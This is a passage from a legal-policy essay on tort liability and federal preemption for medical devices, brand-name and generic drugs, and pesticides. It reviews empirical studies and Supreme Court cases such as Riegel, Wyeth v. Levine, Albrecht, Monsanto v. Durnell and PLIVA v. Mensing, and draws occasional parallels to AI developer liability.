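Medical device companies have long argued that lawsuits stop them from developing new products. Galasso and Luo found that this is true in a narrow area and for a limited time. Firms that faced mass litigation at some point filed an application in the affected category in about 37% of the years when no case was active. During active litigation, that share fell by around 15 percentage points, or about 40%. The median litigation lasted seven years. Applications stayed low in the first year after litigation ended, then returned to about their old level.

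Other firms selling the same kind of device also filed fewer applications, though the drop was only about six points. Applications in other categories did not fall. The defendants filed somewhat more applications elsewhere in the same medical specialty, as if they had moved engineers from one kind of orthopedic implant to another, and their patenting did not slow.

One reason a firm may wait years to replace a product that is getting it sued is that a redesign can look like an admission. Courts differ on whether plaintiffs may use a later change to a product as evidence that the original was defective, and defense lawyers advise caution. The timing of applications fits this explanation. They dropped soon after the litigation began, stayed low however long it lasted, and recovered only when it was over. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, some firms' applications should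 have recovered during the longer cases.

The main weakness is that mass litigation usually follows a problem with the product, and that problem alone might lead a firm to hold back new versions. Galasso and Luo adjusted for adverse event reports and recalls, and found no decline before the suits began. When they also allowed each firm its own trend within very narrow technology areas, the estimated drop shrank to just under 10 points and became less certain.

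They tried to solve this problem by using only the variation in litigation that *Riegel* caused, since the ruling was unrelated to any particular product's faults. They estimated a fall of 141 percentage points in the chance of an application. A probability cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the estimate must reflect something besides active litigation. Most likely, makers responded to *Riegel* before anyone sued them, because fewer expected lawsuits make a new PMA device more attractive even to a firm that has never been a defendant.

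Multiplying the 3.1-point fall in litigation by that oversized effect implies that firms became roughly four points more likely to file an application in a PMA category, relative to a high-risk 510(k) category. This agrees with the direction of Gentry and McMichael's result, but it has the same flaw as the litigation estimate, because trouble in the 510(k) categories after 2008 would also have produced a gap.

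Within the PMA categories, the link between litigation and fewer applications disappeared after *Riegel*. Galasso and Luo suggest this was because the surviving suits were mostly about manufacturing faults, which give a firm less reason to delay a new design. That is plausible, but the post-2008 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the earlier one.

These results, and two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo describe, weaken the claim that tort liability holds back innovation in general. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance premiums also spent more on research. In 2017 Galasso and Luo reported that medical device patenting declined in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to use technology that prevents accidents.

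In at least one clear case, liability did reduce innovation. After the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in new implant technology but no significant change in the suppliers' own polymer patenting. Leaving the market was an easy decision for the suppliers because they earned very little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them. Protection from tort claims is much easier to justify for a company in that position than for one that designs the product and collects most of the profit.

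### Were devices safer after litigation?

Galasso and Luo also compared the harm caused by devices that firms introduced before, during and after litigation. They added up all later adverse event reports for the devices each firm introduced in a category in a given year. The share of reports that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for those introduced before it, and 47 points lower for devices introduced after it ended.

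The absolute number of serious reports also fell, by an estimated 75% or so during litigation and 98% afterward, which is hard to believe. Part of the drop may be because newer devices have had less time to fail. An implant from 2016 had at most four years to generate reports before the data ended, while one from 1998 had more than twenty. The analysis compares devices from the same year across categories, but this removes the problem only if all categories fail at a similar pace, and implants often take years to fail. Galasso and Luo acknowledge that they lacked data on device use and had to assume that doctors did not start withholding the new devices from their sickest patients.

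Their patent evidence avoids these problems but shows much smaller effects. During litigation, the share of a firm's patents in the affected area with words such as "safe" or "failure" in the title or abstract rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a general level of about 6.6%. The share returned to normal when the litigation ended. Firms facing lawsuits seem to put somewhat more work into safety.

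The study compares devices before and after litigation, with PMA and cleared devices mixed together. It does not compare the safety of PMA devices before and after *Riegel*, so it does not test whether the ruling made devices more dangerous by removing the pressure of litigation. Makers of PMA devices also still had to satisfy the FDA and had reputations to protect. The safety results make a harmful effect from the ruling more plausible, but nobody can calculate its size from them.

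### The undisclosed adverse-event reports

Patients can't sue until someone notices that a product is hurting people. For twenty years, the FDA unintentionally tested how much this matters.

In the 1990s, about 15 FDA staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month. To save work, the agency told device makers in 12 product categories in 1997 that they could send quarterly summaries instead of a separate report on each event. Summaries began to arrive at the end of 1999. The program grew to 102 categories and took in 5.8 million reports, while the public database received 8.2 million over the same period for more than 4,000 categories. The FDA did not publish the summaries and later explained that their format did not fit its database. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that even a former FDA commissioner had not heard of the program. The FDA closed it that June.

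Galasso and Luo found that an extra thousand public reports on a firm's devices in a year was associated with a 0.4-point increase in the chance of active litigation, which would double the average chance. An extra thousand undisclosed reports was associated with no increase. The result held when they left out the original 12 categories, where lawyers might already have known about the problems.

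The undisclosed reports were not a random sample. The FDA barred makers from using the summaries for deaths and some serious injuries, and the firms that knew how to use the program were mostly those that had been in the first 12 categories. The missing lawsuits may therefore partly reflect milder events, although 39% of the undisclosed reports involved injury or death. The simplest explanation, which is also a good one, is that plaintiffs' lawyers look for cases in the public database and could not search the undisclosed reports.

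A low number of lawsuits under a compliance defense is therefore poor evidence of safety. A legislature that wants tort law to remain a backstop has to ensure that reports of harm are public. This includes harm from AI, because developers hold most of the records of how their models fail.

### Devices that moved to a lower risk class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) is the study that measures injuries. In 1996 and 1998, the FDA stopped requiring 510(k) review for some moderate-risk Class II device types, including some hospital beds, and treated them as low-risk Class I devices. Rogers argues that this also removed a compliance defense, because courts in the 1990s often treated 510(k) clearance as protection from tort claims. If that is right, makers faced less regulation and more liability at the same time.

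Rogers compared these device types with three other groups: types with similar numbers before the change, types that treat similar conditions, and Class II types that the FDA did not move until 2019. The table gives the estimated change in reported events per device type per year.

| Reported event | Average before the change | Compared with matched types | Compared with types for similar conditions | Compared with types moved in 2019 |
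|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalization | 0.14 | −1.77 | −1.12 | −3.39 |
| Life-threatening event | 0.07 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −7.08 |
| Death | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

All nine estimates are negative, though only three are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Eight of the nine are larger in size than the average before the change. Hospitalizations averaged 0.14 a year before the change, for example, so they could not have fallen by the estimated 1.77. Instead, they rose by less than they did for other devices. Makers' own reports entered the public database in 1996, the year of the first reclassifications, and the counts rose sharply for nearly all devices. Rogers estimates that the affected devices had 61% to 71% fewer hospitalizations than they would have had without the change.

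Record-keeping also changed in 1996, so the result deserves some suspicion, and Rogers checked it in several ways. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers had no such break in record-keeping, and they also declined relative to the comparison group. For 15 device types with insurance claims data, the improvement remained after dividing the number of reports by the number of procedures. The chance that a year's patents for a device type included at least one about safety roughly doubled, from about 5%.

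The best evidence that liability was the cause comes from comparing firms by size. A company with $5 million in assets has little reason to care whether a verdict is $10 million or $100 million, because either would bankrupt it, while a company with billions would have to pay in full. If fear of damages drove the improvement, large firms should have improved more, and they did. They became more than 150% more likely to produce a safety patent, while smaller firms responded less and saw a smaller drop in serious events. Even the small firms in this comparison were publicly traded, so the comparison leaves out the startups that have the least to lose. Rogers suggests requiring small makers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at risk would monitor them.

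In 2015 the FDA removed the 510(k) requirement from more than 200 other Class II types. Most of these devices already lacked protection from tort claims. Rogers found no significant change in serious events, although the number of newly patenting firms nearly doubled within two years. This counts against the idea that competition from new firms made devices safer in the 1990s, since the 2015 change seems to have attracted more new firms without improving safety.

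### The problem with the legal premise

The liability explanation works only if makers had a defense in 1996 and 1998 that they lost when the FDA moved their devices to Class I. But in June 1996, *Lohr* removed most of that defense for all makers of Class II devices, whether or not the FDA moved their products, so the makers in the second group had little of it left by 1998.

Rogers recognizes that *Lohr* weakened preemption for Class II devices, and uses this to explain why nothing changed in 2015. But the same reasoning applies to 1998. The paper's formal model also assumes that a regulated maker pays no damages, which was never true for makers of cleared devices after *Lohr*.

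The comparison groups can help test how serious this is. Some of the matched devices were already in Class I and had no clearance to rely on, so *Lohr* changed nothing for them. The affected types could have improved relative to those devices because they had lost a defense, though the Court took it away rather than the FDA. But the types that moved in 2019 were still in Class II in 1996, so *Lohr* affected them equally. If the loss of preemption explained the improvement, there should be little or no difference between them and the affected types, but two of the three estimates against that group are the largest in the table.

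Some protection may have survived *Lohr*. A maker could still cite the FDA's clearance to a jury as evidence of care. Some later courts also found preemption where the FDA had set "special controls" (specific rules for a type of device), as a Utah court did in 2019 in a case about contact-lens disinfectant. But most of the types that the FDA moved in 2015 had no special controls, and the hospital beds of the 1990s may not have been very different. Separate results for the 1996 and 1998 groups would help, because only the 1996 group could have had much of a defense to lose.

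The legal change should have been greater for another group in the study. Rogers also followed 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses and spinal fusion devices, and treated their makers as keeping their compliance defense. Under *Lohr* and *Riegel*, though, these makers lost the strong protection that comes with PMA and were left with the much weaker protection of a cleared device. If more liability reliably made devices safer, these devices should have become safer.

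After the device types were reclassified, submissions of new devices rose from about one per type per year to about four. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three per type per year, from a base of 0.25, although only the comparison with matched types was statistically significant. The makers escaped a demanding FDA review at the same time as they lost protection from lawsuits. Most of the reclassifications also came before *Riegel* had settled the law, and special controls may have preserved some of that protection. The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of liability from the effect of review, but they do suggest that tort law did not fully make up for the lost review.

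### Older products

Rogers offers another explanation for the pattern, that the safety effects depend on how long a type of device has been around. Early on, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and an outside review may catch a problem. After several decades the failures are familiar and engineers have written standards to prevent them, so the review adds less.

Moving a device type from Class III to Class II was associated with worse safety only when the type was less than about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff was about 63 years. These are rough estimates. A language model supplied the dates of origin for the Class II devices, and the relationship between age and safety for those devices was statistically weak when Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports.

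Rogers treats age and liability as working together, with age predicting which devices improve and liability predicting which firms improve them. But age, or something close to it, could account for much of the 1990s result on its own. In 1998 the FDA selected device types with no recent reported deaths and well-understood characteristics. It would not be surprising if reports, which were rising everywhere, rose less for these devices. The difference between large and small firms is harder to explain this way, because firms of both sizes made the same types of device.

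If the age effect is real, a legislature can most safely relax outside review for products whose problems have already become known through decades of use. Frontier AI models are far too new to have that record.

### Recalls by review route

Recalls should give a cleaner measure than adverse event reports, because the FDA supervises them and a firm cannot easily hide one. But comparing the number of recalls from each review route can mislead, because far more devices go through the lighter one. Galasso and Luo counted 86,856 new applications for 510(k) clearance, the lighter route, from 1995 to 2020 and only 888 original PMA applications. If devices from both routes were equally likely to be recalled, cleared devices would account for about 99% of recalls. If they accounted for 95% instead, PMA devices would be about five times as likely to be recalled as cleared ones.

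Even that higher rate would not show that PMA review works badly, because the devices that go through it are riskier and often change a great deal after approval. A fair comparison would need similar devices that went through different routes, or the same devices before and after their route changed.

Rogers compared recalls of device types that moved to Class I in the 1990s with recalls of matched types. Usable recall data begin only in 2000, so the years around the change are missing. For about seven years after the change, the two groups had similar numbers of recalls. The affected types then began to have fewer, and the difference eventually reached about half a recall per type per year, or roughly 50% less than the matched types. A delay like this is possible if makers started designing safer products when they lost a defense, because new designs take years to reach patients. But over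 so long a delay, other causes could also have produced the difference.

Recalls showed no meaningful difference for up to eight years after the 2015 change. Rogers takes this as further support for the liability explanation. But in the earlier group the difference appeared only after about seven years, so the newer data cover barely enough time to show an effect.

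## Wyeth v. Levine: brand-name drugs and the duty to update warnings

On April 7, 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her local clinic with a migraine. The staff injected Demerol into a muscle for the headache and Phenergan, an antihistamine made by Wyeth, for the nausea. She got no relief and came back later that day for a second dose of both. This time a physician assistant gave her the Phenergan by IV push, injecting it directly into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery, where it causes irreversible gangrene. Doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her whole forearm.

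An IV drip would have been much safer. The clinician first runs saline into the vein and then adds the drug. Saline doesn't flow properly if the catheter has missed the vein, so the drip almost eliminates the risk. Phenergan's label had a warning about gangrene and amputation after accidental injection into an artery. It also had advice that a working IV line is usually preferable for irritating drugs, but no specific warning about IV push.

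Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth in Vermont. Following the ordinary rule, the trial judge told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate. The jurors awarded her $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for the settlement.

Wyeth appealed on the ground that the FDA had approved the drug in 1955 and later approved changes to its label. Medtronic had recently won *Riegel* with much the same argument. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

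### Why FDA approval did not protect Wyeth

Congress never gave prescription drugs a preemption clause like the one that had protected Medtronic, and its 1962 amendments to the drug law preserved state law unless there was a "direct and positive conflict." Wyeth therefore had to argue for implied preemption. It said it could not obey both Vermont and federal law, and that verdicts like Levine's obstructed what Congress wanted the FDA to do.

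The first argument failed because of an FDA regulation called the changes-being-effected rule. A drug maker normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label, but this rule lets it add or strengthen a warning or an instruction for safer use as soon as it files its application. The FDA can still reject the change after reviewing it. Wyeth could therefore have told doctors to prefer the drip as soon as it applied to change the label.

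Wyeth replied that the rule, as the FDA had amended it in 2008, covers only "newly acquired information," and that Levine had not pointed to any. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, noted that the FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new information. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and an amputation. When Wyeth learned of the first in 1967, it worked with the FDA on the label. As more cases followed, it could have analyzed them together and strengthened the warning. Wyeth also claimed that changing an approved label on its own would have broken federal law, but neither it nor the government could name a case in which the FDA had acted against a company for strengthening a warning under the rule.

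Stevens thought Wyeth had misunderstood federal law, which makes the manufacturer responsible for writing an adequate label and keeping it adequate for as long as the drug is on the market. Until 2007, the FDA could not order manufacturers to revise their labels. When Congress gave the FDA that power, it left out a Senate provision that would have required the agency to approve every label change in advance, and it restated the manufacturer's duty to keep the label current.

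Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, a maker can still defeat a failure-to-warn claim with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning, but Wyeth had very little. In 1987 the FDA suggested new wording on the risk of hitting an artery, and in 1988 Wyeth submitted a label with that wording. The agency did not respond until 1996, when it told the company to keep the existing text. The Vermont courts found that the 1988 wording was no stronger than the old wording. The federal government, which supported Wyeth in the case, conceded that the FDA had apparently rejected the 1988 wording for formatting reasons.

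This test is close to Geistfeld's view that compliance should be a complete defense only if the regulator considered the precaution and rejected it. The FDA had reviewed Phenergan as a whole, just as it had reviewed Medtronic's catheter. In the majority's view, though, it had never decided against the warning Levine wanted, a gap that would not have mattered under *Riegel*.

An AI developer is in much the same position as Wyeth. It writes its own framework and can tighten that framework when it learns of a new danger, so it can rarely claim that the law kept it from doing more.

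### The 2006 preamble

Wyeth's second argument relied mostly on the FDA's opinion. In 2006 the agency issued a regulation on the content and format of drug labels. In the preamble, which lacks the force of law, it declared that federal law sets both a floor and a ceiling for labels and that approval preempts contrary state law. This was a change of position, like the one the agency had made on medical devices a few years earlier.

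The majority gave the preamble no weight. When the FDA proposed the regulation in December 2000, it said the rule would not preempt state law, and it never gave the states a chance to comment on the opposite position. For decades it had described its labeling rules as minimum standards, and it did not explain how lawsuits had interfered with its work during that time. Stevens also cited a 2008 report by the majority staff of a House committee, which found that the FDA's chief counsel's office had ignored warnings from the agency's scientists and career officials, who thought the preemption language overstated how well the approval process kept labels accurate and up to date.

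An agency can still set a ceiling if it follows the proper process. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to phase in a mix of airbags, automatic seatbelts and other restraints. The department had adopted that policy through formal rulemaking and put its reasons on record. Justice Breyer, who joined the majority in *Levine*, wrote separately that the FDA might also issue regulations specifying when a label is a ceiling. Patients and states could at least contest such a regulation before it took effect.

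### Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia, thought the majority had the history wrong. In 1975, FDA officials who knew of five amputations proposed that Phenergan not be used with Tubex, a syringe system that works only by IV push. The agency and Wyeth agreed on better instructions instead. The next year an advisory committee recommended another warning about IV push, but not a ban. In 1987 the FDA supported its proposed wording with a long list of medical articles, one of which compared the push and drip methods. Alito concluded that the FDA had weighed the risks of IV push against its benefits and kept it as a last resort for patients like Levine, who was vomiting and in severe pain.

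Alito also doubted that a better label would have saved Levine's arm. By his count, the physician assistant disregarded at least six warnings. She gave a double dose, injected it at the inside of the elbow, where arteries often lie near the surface, and continued after Levine complained of burning. Alito then repeated the argument from *Riegel* that juries see only the patients a product has hurt. He found it odd that a Vermont jury could be stricter about a nausea drug than the FDA was about Mustargen, a cancer drug that is an injectable form of mustard gas, whose approved label allowed doctors to inject it directly into a vein.

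Alito shows fairly convincingly that the FDA gave IV push more than the "passing attention" the trial judge described. Levine's own lawyers had argued that Wyeth's 1988 wording would have prevented the accident, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that it was no stronger than the existing warning. But the FDA could allow IV push without forbidding a stronger warning about it. The agency had asked Wyeth for more warnings in 1976 and again in 1987, so it seems unlikely to have refused a clear one that Wyeth offered. Alito's point about the physician assistant is better, but it concerns what caused the injury rather than preemption. The jury had decided that question against Wyeth, and Wyeth no longer disputed it.

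### Merck v. Albrecht and the Fosamax cases

The clear-evidence test left open how a company could prove what a regulator would have done. Courts have argued about this for years in litigation over Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. When the FDA approved it in 1995, the label had no warning about atypical femoral fractures, a type of thigh bone break, because the link to the drug was still speculative. In 2008, Merck asked to mention such fractures on the label, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). The FDA rejected Merck's proposed warning. In 2011, after stronger evidence had emerged, the agency ordered Merck to add one, according to Chan Robles' *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*. Patients who had suffered these fractures sued over the missing warning.

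In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts with a more exact test, which SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* summarizes. A drug maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law requires, and that the FDA then told the maker that it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the maker has shown this. All nine justices agreed on the result, but RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Justice Thomas would have rejected Merck's defense outright because no statute, regulation or other action with the force of law had stopped Merck from adding a warning.

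The trial court ruled for Merck in 2022, according to Sills Cummis' *Here We Go Again The Fosamax Preemption Saga Continues* (2024). The Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, reversed in September 2024. Winston & Strawn, a law firm writing from the defense side, says the judges found the FDA's refusal letter ambiguous. The agency may have seen too little evidence that Fosamax caused the fractures, or it may have objected that Merck's draft misdescribed the injury as "stress fractures." In the second case, it might have accepted better wording. The judges called the case close and applied a "heavy" presumption against preemption.

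Merck took the case to the Supreme Court again. It asked whether a company can be liable for not giving a warning after it told the FDA everything and the FDA formally said no, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corporation v. Albrecht*. Liability would be unfair if the FDA had rejected the substance of the warning, but Merck could have tried again if the FDA had rejected only the wording. The justices declined to hear the case on June 16, 2025, which allowed 1,046 cases to continue, as Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025) reported.

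These patients won the preemption argument but have not yet had a trial. Tavrn, a legal software vendor, reports that the federal judge reinstated the cases in April 2025 but paused the exchange of evidence. On July 1, 2026, 550 cases were pending, with no schedule for test trials and no general settlement. The total does not show whether the other plaintiffs settled, gave up or lost. In the New Jersey state courts, both sides asked for a pause, and the New Jersey Superior Court's *Case Management Order* (2025) granted one until January 20, 2026. Under an order from the New Jersey Courts (2026), issued ten days after the pause ended, plaintiffs could lose their cases if they failed to file a required certification on time.

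*Albrecht* suggests a narrower protection for AI developers than a shield for following their own framework. A developer could be protected for one particular risk if it gave a regulator everything it knew about the risk, proposed a safeguard, and received a written answer that the safeguard was unwarranted. This would give companies a reason to disclose dangers early. But the regulator would need the expertise and authority to answer, and its answer would have to be clearer than the FDA's letter to Merck.

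### Monsanto v. Durnell

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on another missing warning, on a weedkiller. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued its maker, Monsanto, in Missouri for failing to warn of the risk, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. Seven justices sided with Monsanto, holding that federal law preempts his claim.

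The Environmental Protection Agency must approve a pesticide's label before the product goes on sale, and federal pesticide law has a preemption clause nearly identical to the one for medical devices. Justice Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive" and treated the approved label as a federal requirement, so he considered a Missouri duty to add a cancer warning an additional requirement.

He did not discuss *Levine*, but the two results are consistent. Federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs, and a drug maker can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. According to the majority, a pesticide maker has to wait for the EPA's approval.

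Justice Jackson, in a dissent that Justice Gorsuch joined, disputed this last point. She had found at least six occasions when the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without advance approval. Kavanaugh answered that even if Monsanto could do the same, a state rule requiring the warning would still add to the EPA's requirements, because the EPA did not require it. The Eighth Circuit had reasoned the same way about warnings on Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead. Under express preemption clauses like these, a company may be free to give a warning and still not be liable for leaving it out.

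Jackson mainly argued that Durnell had a parallel claim, because federal law already requires every pesticide label to include the warnings needed to protect health, and Missouri law required nothing more. The EPA's registration of a pesticide is also no defense to a federal charge that its label is inadequate. She noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning about leaks. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto the user, and it penalized Monsanto even though the company had used the approved label.

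Kavanaugh replied that the provision on registration applies only to the EPA's own enforcement. He also thought the EPA had enough ways to deal with new evidence, because makers must report harmful effects, the agency reviews each pesticide at least every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to change a label.

Monsanto had a stronger case for deference than Wyeth did. The EPA had repeatedly studied whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, causes cancer, and concluded each time that it probably does not. Although a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the agency's conclusion. But most of Kavanaugh's reasoning rests on the approved label rather than on the quality of this research. A pesticide maker would probably have the same protection against a claim about a disease the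 EPA had barely considered.

The ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). Dechert, another law firm, expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. That is probably too broad for over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, because Stevens noted in *Levine* that Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it wrote the clauses for those products in 1997. If Congress asks an agency to approve AI safety frameworks, including a similar provision could decide whether people harmed by a model can still sue.

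### What continued liability did for patients

*Levine* left the law on brand-name drugs roughly where it had been, which makes its effects much harder to measure than those of *Riegel*.

Stevens wrote that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and push makers to disclose risks promptly. He cited the views of former FDA commissioners and several reports that the agency, which had about 11,000 drugs to monitor, was short of money and staff. Those reports show that the FDA needs help, but not how much of it lawsuits provide. Neither he nor Alito cited any count of how many hazards lawsuits had exposed or how many label changes they had prompted.

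Alito's dissent contains the best example in the case of lawsuits bringing a danger to the regulator's attention and leading to a better label. At the 1975 meeting on Phenergan, an FDA official explained that the agency's concern about IV push came from malpractice suits against doctors and hospitals. The advisory committee met the next year, and the FDA then told Wyeth to add more prominent warnings.

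But the same history shows how weak the pressure can be. Amputations continued for another 25 years, and Wyeth never added a specific warning about IV push, even though it could have strengthened the warning and patients could have sued it for failing to. A company may decide that an occasional verdict costs less than discouraging doctors from using its drug, or it may not look at the reports together. The opinions do not reveal which explanation fits Wyeth.

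Fosamax is weaker evidence that lawsuits reveal risks. Merck itself raised the fractures with the FDA in 2008, and the agency ordered the warning three years later. The suits might compensate people who broke a leg before the warning, but that is different from discovering the risk.

The main argument against this kind of liability is that it leads to over-warning. Patients sue over missing warnings and almost never over unnecessary ones, so a cautious company will add too many. Doctors may then stop reading the label, or patients may refuse a drug that would help them. For instance, a woman worried about a rare thigh fracture might give up a drug that protects her from more common fractures.

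The physician assistant who treated Levine may be an example of the harm from over-warning, since she overlooked a label already full of warnings. Her mistake also supports the other side, because one plain instruction to use the drip might have been more useful than another paragraph about arteries. The FDA can limit over-warning by rejecting label changes, as it did with Merck's. The justices had no figures on how many weak warnings get past the FDA or whether doctors prescribe differently because of them.

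The evidence on prices is just as limited. Breyer wrote only that "some have argued" that lawsuits can make drugs too expensive for the people who need them, and he cited a single book chapter from 1991.

Examples of withdrawn products are ambiguous too. Levine's lawyers presented evidence that Pfizer had withdrawn Vistaril, another nausea drug, from intravenous use after it caused gangrene and amputations. Alito wrote that the FDA had prohibited that use. In either case, patients lost a dangerous way of taking the drug rather than the drug itself. Monsanto has phased out glyphosate in its Roundup products for home use, apparently in response to the lawsuits, but the Supreme Court mentioned the change without giving a reason. Liability more clearly led suppliers to stop selling to implant makers, but the maker of a successful brand-name drug has much more to lose by leaving its market.

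A better test would compare brand-name drugs with similar generic drugs, because since 2011 patients have not been able to sue generic manufacturers over warnings.

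## PLIVA v. Mensing: generic drugs and warnings no maker could change

If Diana Levine's clinic had injected her with a generic copy of Phenergan, she would almost certainly have no claim against its maker today, even though the drug and the label would have been the same. This is because the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) blocks failure-to-warn claims against generic drug makers.

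In 1984 Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, which let a company copy an approved drug without repeating the clinical trials. The copy must have the same active ingredient, strength, form and safety label as the brand-name drug. The FDA treats the labeling requirement as a permanent duty of "sameness." A generic maker may change its warnings to match a new brand-name label, or when the FDA tells it to, but it may not add a warning on its own judgment. Brand-name makers may add warnings on their own, which is why Wyeth lost to Levine.

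The 1984 law made drugs much cheaper, and generics grew from an estimated 19% of drugs sold that year to 75% of prescriptions in 2009. Every state has a law on substituting generics for brand-name drugs, and some states require pharmacists to make the substitution in certain circumstances. So a rule about generic labels affects most prescriptions Americans fill.

### Metoclopramide

Metoclopramide, which Wyeth once sold as Reglan, speeds the movement of food through the digestive system. The FDA approved the tablets in 1980, and generic versions followed five years later. Long use can cause tardive dyskinesia, an often irreversible disorder that causes involuntary grimacing, lip-smacking and limb movements. Studies cited by the Supreme Court found it in up to 29% of patients who took the drug for several years.

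The label had mentioned the disorder since 1985, along with a note that nobody had evaluated treatment longer than 12 weeks. In 2004 the brand-name maker added that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks. In 2009 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind.

Doctors prescribed Reglan to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and Julie Demahy in 2002. Their pharmacists gave them generic metoclopramide, and after taking it for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia. They sued the generic makers under Minnesota and Louisiana law, alleging that the companies knew or should have known that the risk was far greater than the label indicated.

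The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the generic makers could have strengthened the label at once or written to doctors. The FDA said either step would have violated the requirement that a generic's label match the brand-name label. A letter from the generic makers alone might also have misled doctors into thinking the generic differed from the brand-name drug. The Court deferred to the FDA on both points.

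The makers' only remaining option was to ask the FDA for a stronger label. If the agency agreed, it would work out new wording with the brand-name maker, and the generic labels would change to match. The FDA said that generic makers had to ask for a stronger warning if they thought one was needed. The companies denied having this duty and said there was no evidence that a generic maker had ever acted on it.

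Justice Thomas, writing for a 5–4 majority, assumed that the duty existed but still ruled for the companies. In his view, preemption depends on whether a company can "independently" do under federal law what state law requires. State law required a safer label, and the makers could not produce one without decisions by the FDA and the brand-name company. If the possibility of help from others were enough to avoid preemption, he argued, a company could also be expected to persuade Congress to amend the law, and state and federal law would almost never conflict.

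Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that asking the FDA to use an existing procedure is nothing like asking Congress for a new law. A brand-name maker's new warning also lasts only if the FDA accepts it, and *Levine* had required Wyeth to prove that the FDA would have refused. She would have required the same of generic makers, who could have won by showing that the FDA had rejected their request, had not yet answered it, or had considered the same evidence and left the label unchanged.

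I think this is the better reading of *Levine*, and it would also have given the makers a reason to speak up.

Under Thomas's rule, a company that never contacts the FDA is as safe from these suits as one that asks for a warning and gets turned down.

Sotomayor's best-known objection is that a patient's right to sue now depends on the "happenstance" of whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic. Patients often have no say, because state law or their insurance determines which they get or because they cannot afford the brand-name drug. Thomas conceded that the distinction "makes little sense" from the women's perspective, but replied that Congress had created two sets of rules and that Congress or the FDA could change them.

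### Sulindac and the option to stop selling

Two years later the Court extended this protection to claims about a drug's design. In 2004 Karen Bartlett's doctor prescribed the anti-inflammatory drug Clinoril for shoulder pain, and her pharmacist dispensed a generic version, sulindac, made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare reaction in which the skin comes off, and was left nearly blind. According to Courthouse News, she lost 60% to 65% of the outer layer of her skin and spent 70 days in the hospital. The label did not specifically mention the condition, though by 2005 the FDA had recommended a more explicit warning for the whole class of drugs.

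A jury awarded Bartlett more than $21 million on the theory that sulindac's design was defective. Justia's *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) summarizes why the Supreme Court threw out the award. Mutual could not change the drug, because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the original and sulindac's chemistry is too simple to redesign. Mutual could make the drug safer only by strengthening the warning, and *Mensing* had already established that federal law forbade this.

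The lower court had upheld the verdict because Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling sulindac. Justice Alito, writing for another 5–4 majority, rejected this argument. Singh (2013) explains in *Details* that the makers in *Mensing* could also have stopped selling, and the Court had still found preemption.

A damages award does not order a company to leave the market, though Alito had a point, since almost any conflict between two laws disappears if the company closes down. Mutual could have kept selling sulindac and paid the few patients who suffered this reaction, as Justice Breyer suggested in his dissent. Tort law often gives companies that choice when they cannot make a useful product any safer. The counterargument is that Congress wanted cheap generics. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* quotes Alito as writing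 that the federal system leaves their makers "incapable of modifying either the drugs' composition or their warnings."

The two rulings left generic makers "almost entirely immune" to such suits, according to RAPS's *Trial Lawyers Favoring FDA's Generic Drug Labeling*. Some courts still allowed claims that a company had failed to copy the brand-name label. In 2013, for example, the Sixth Circuit let Eleanor Fulgenzi sue PLIVA for leaving the 2004 limit of 12 weeks off its metoclopramide label. Such a claim helps only patients whose injury might have been avoided with a correctly copied label.

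### Suing the company that wrote the label

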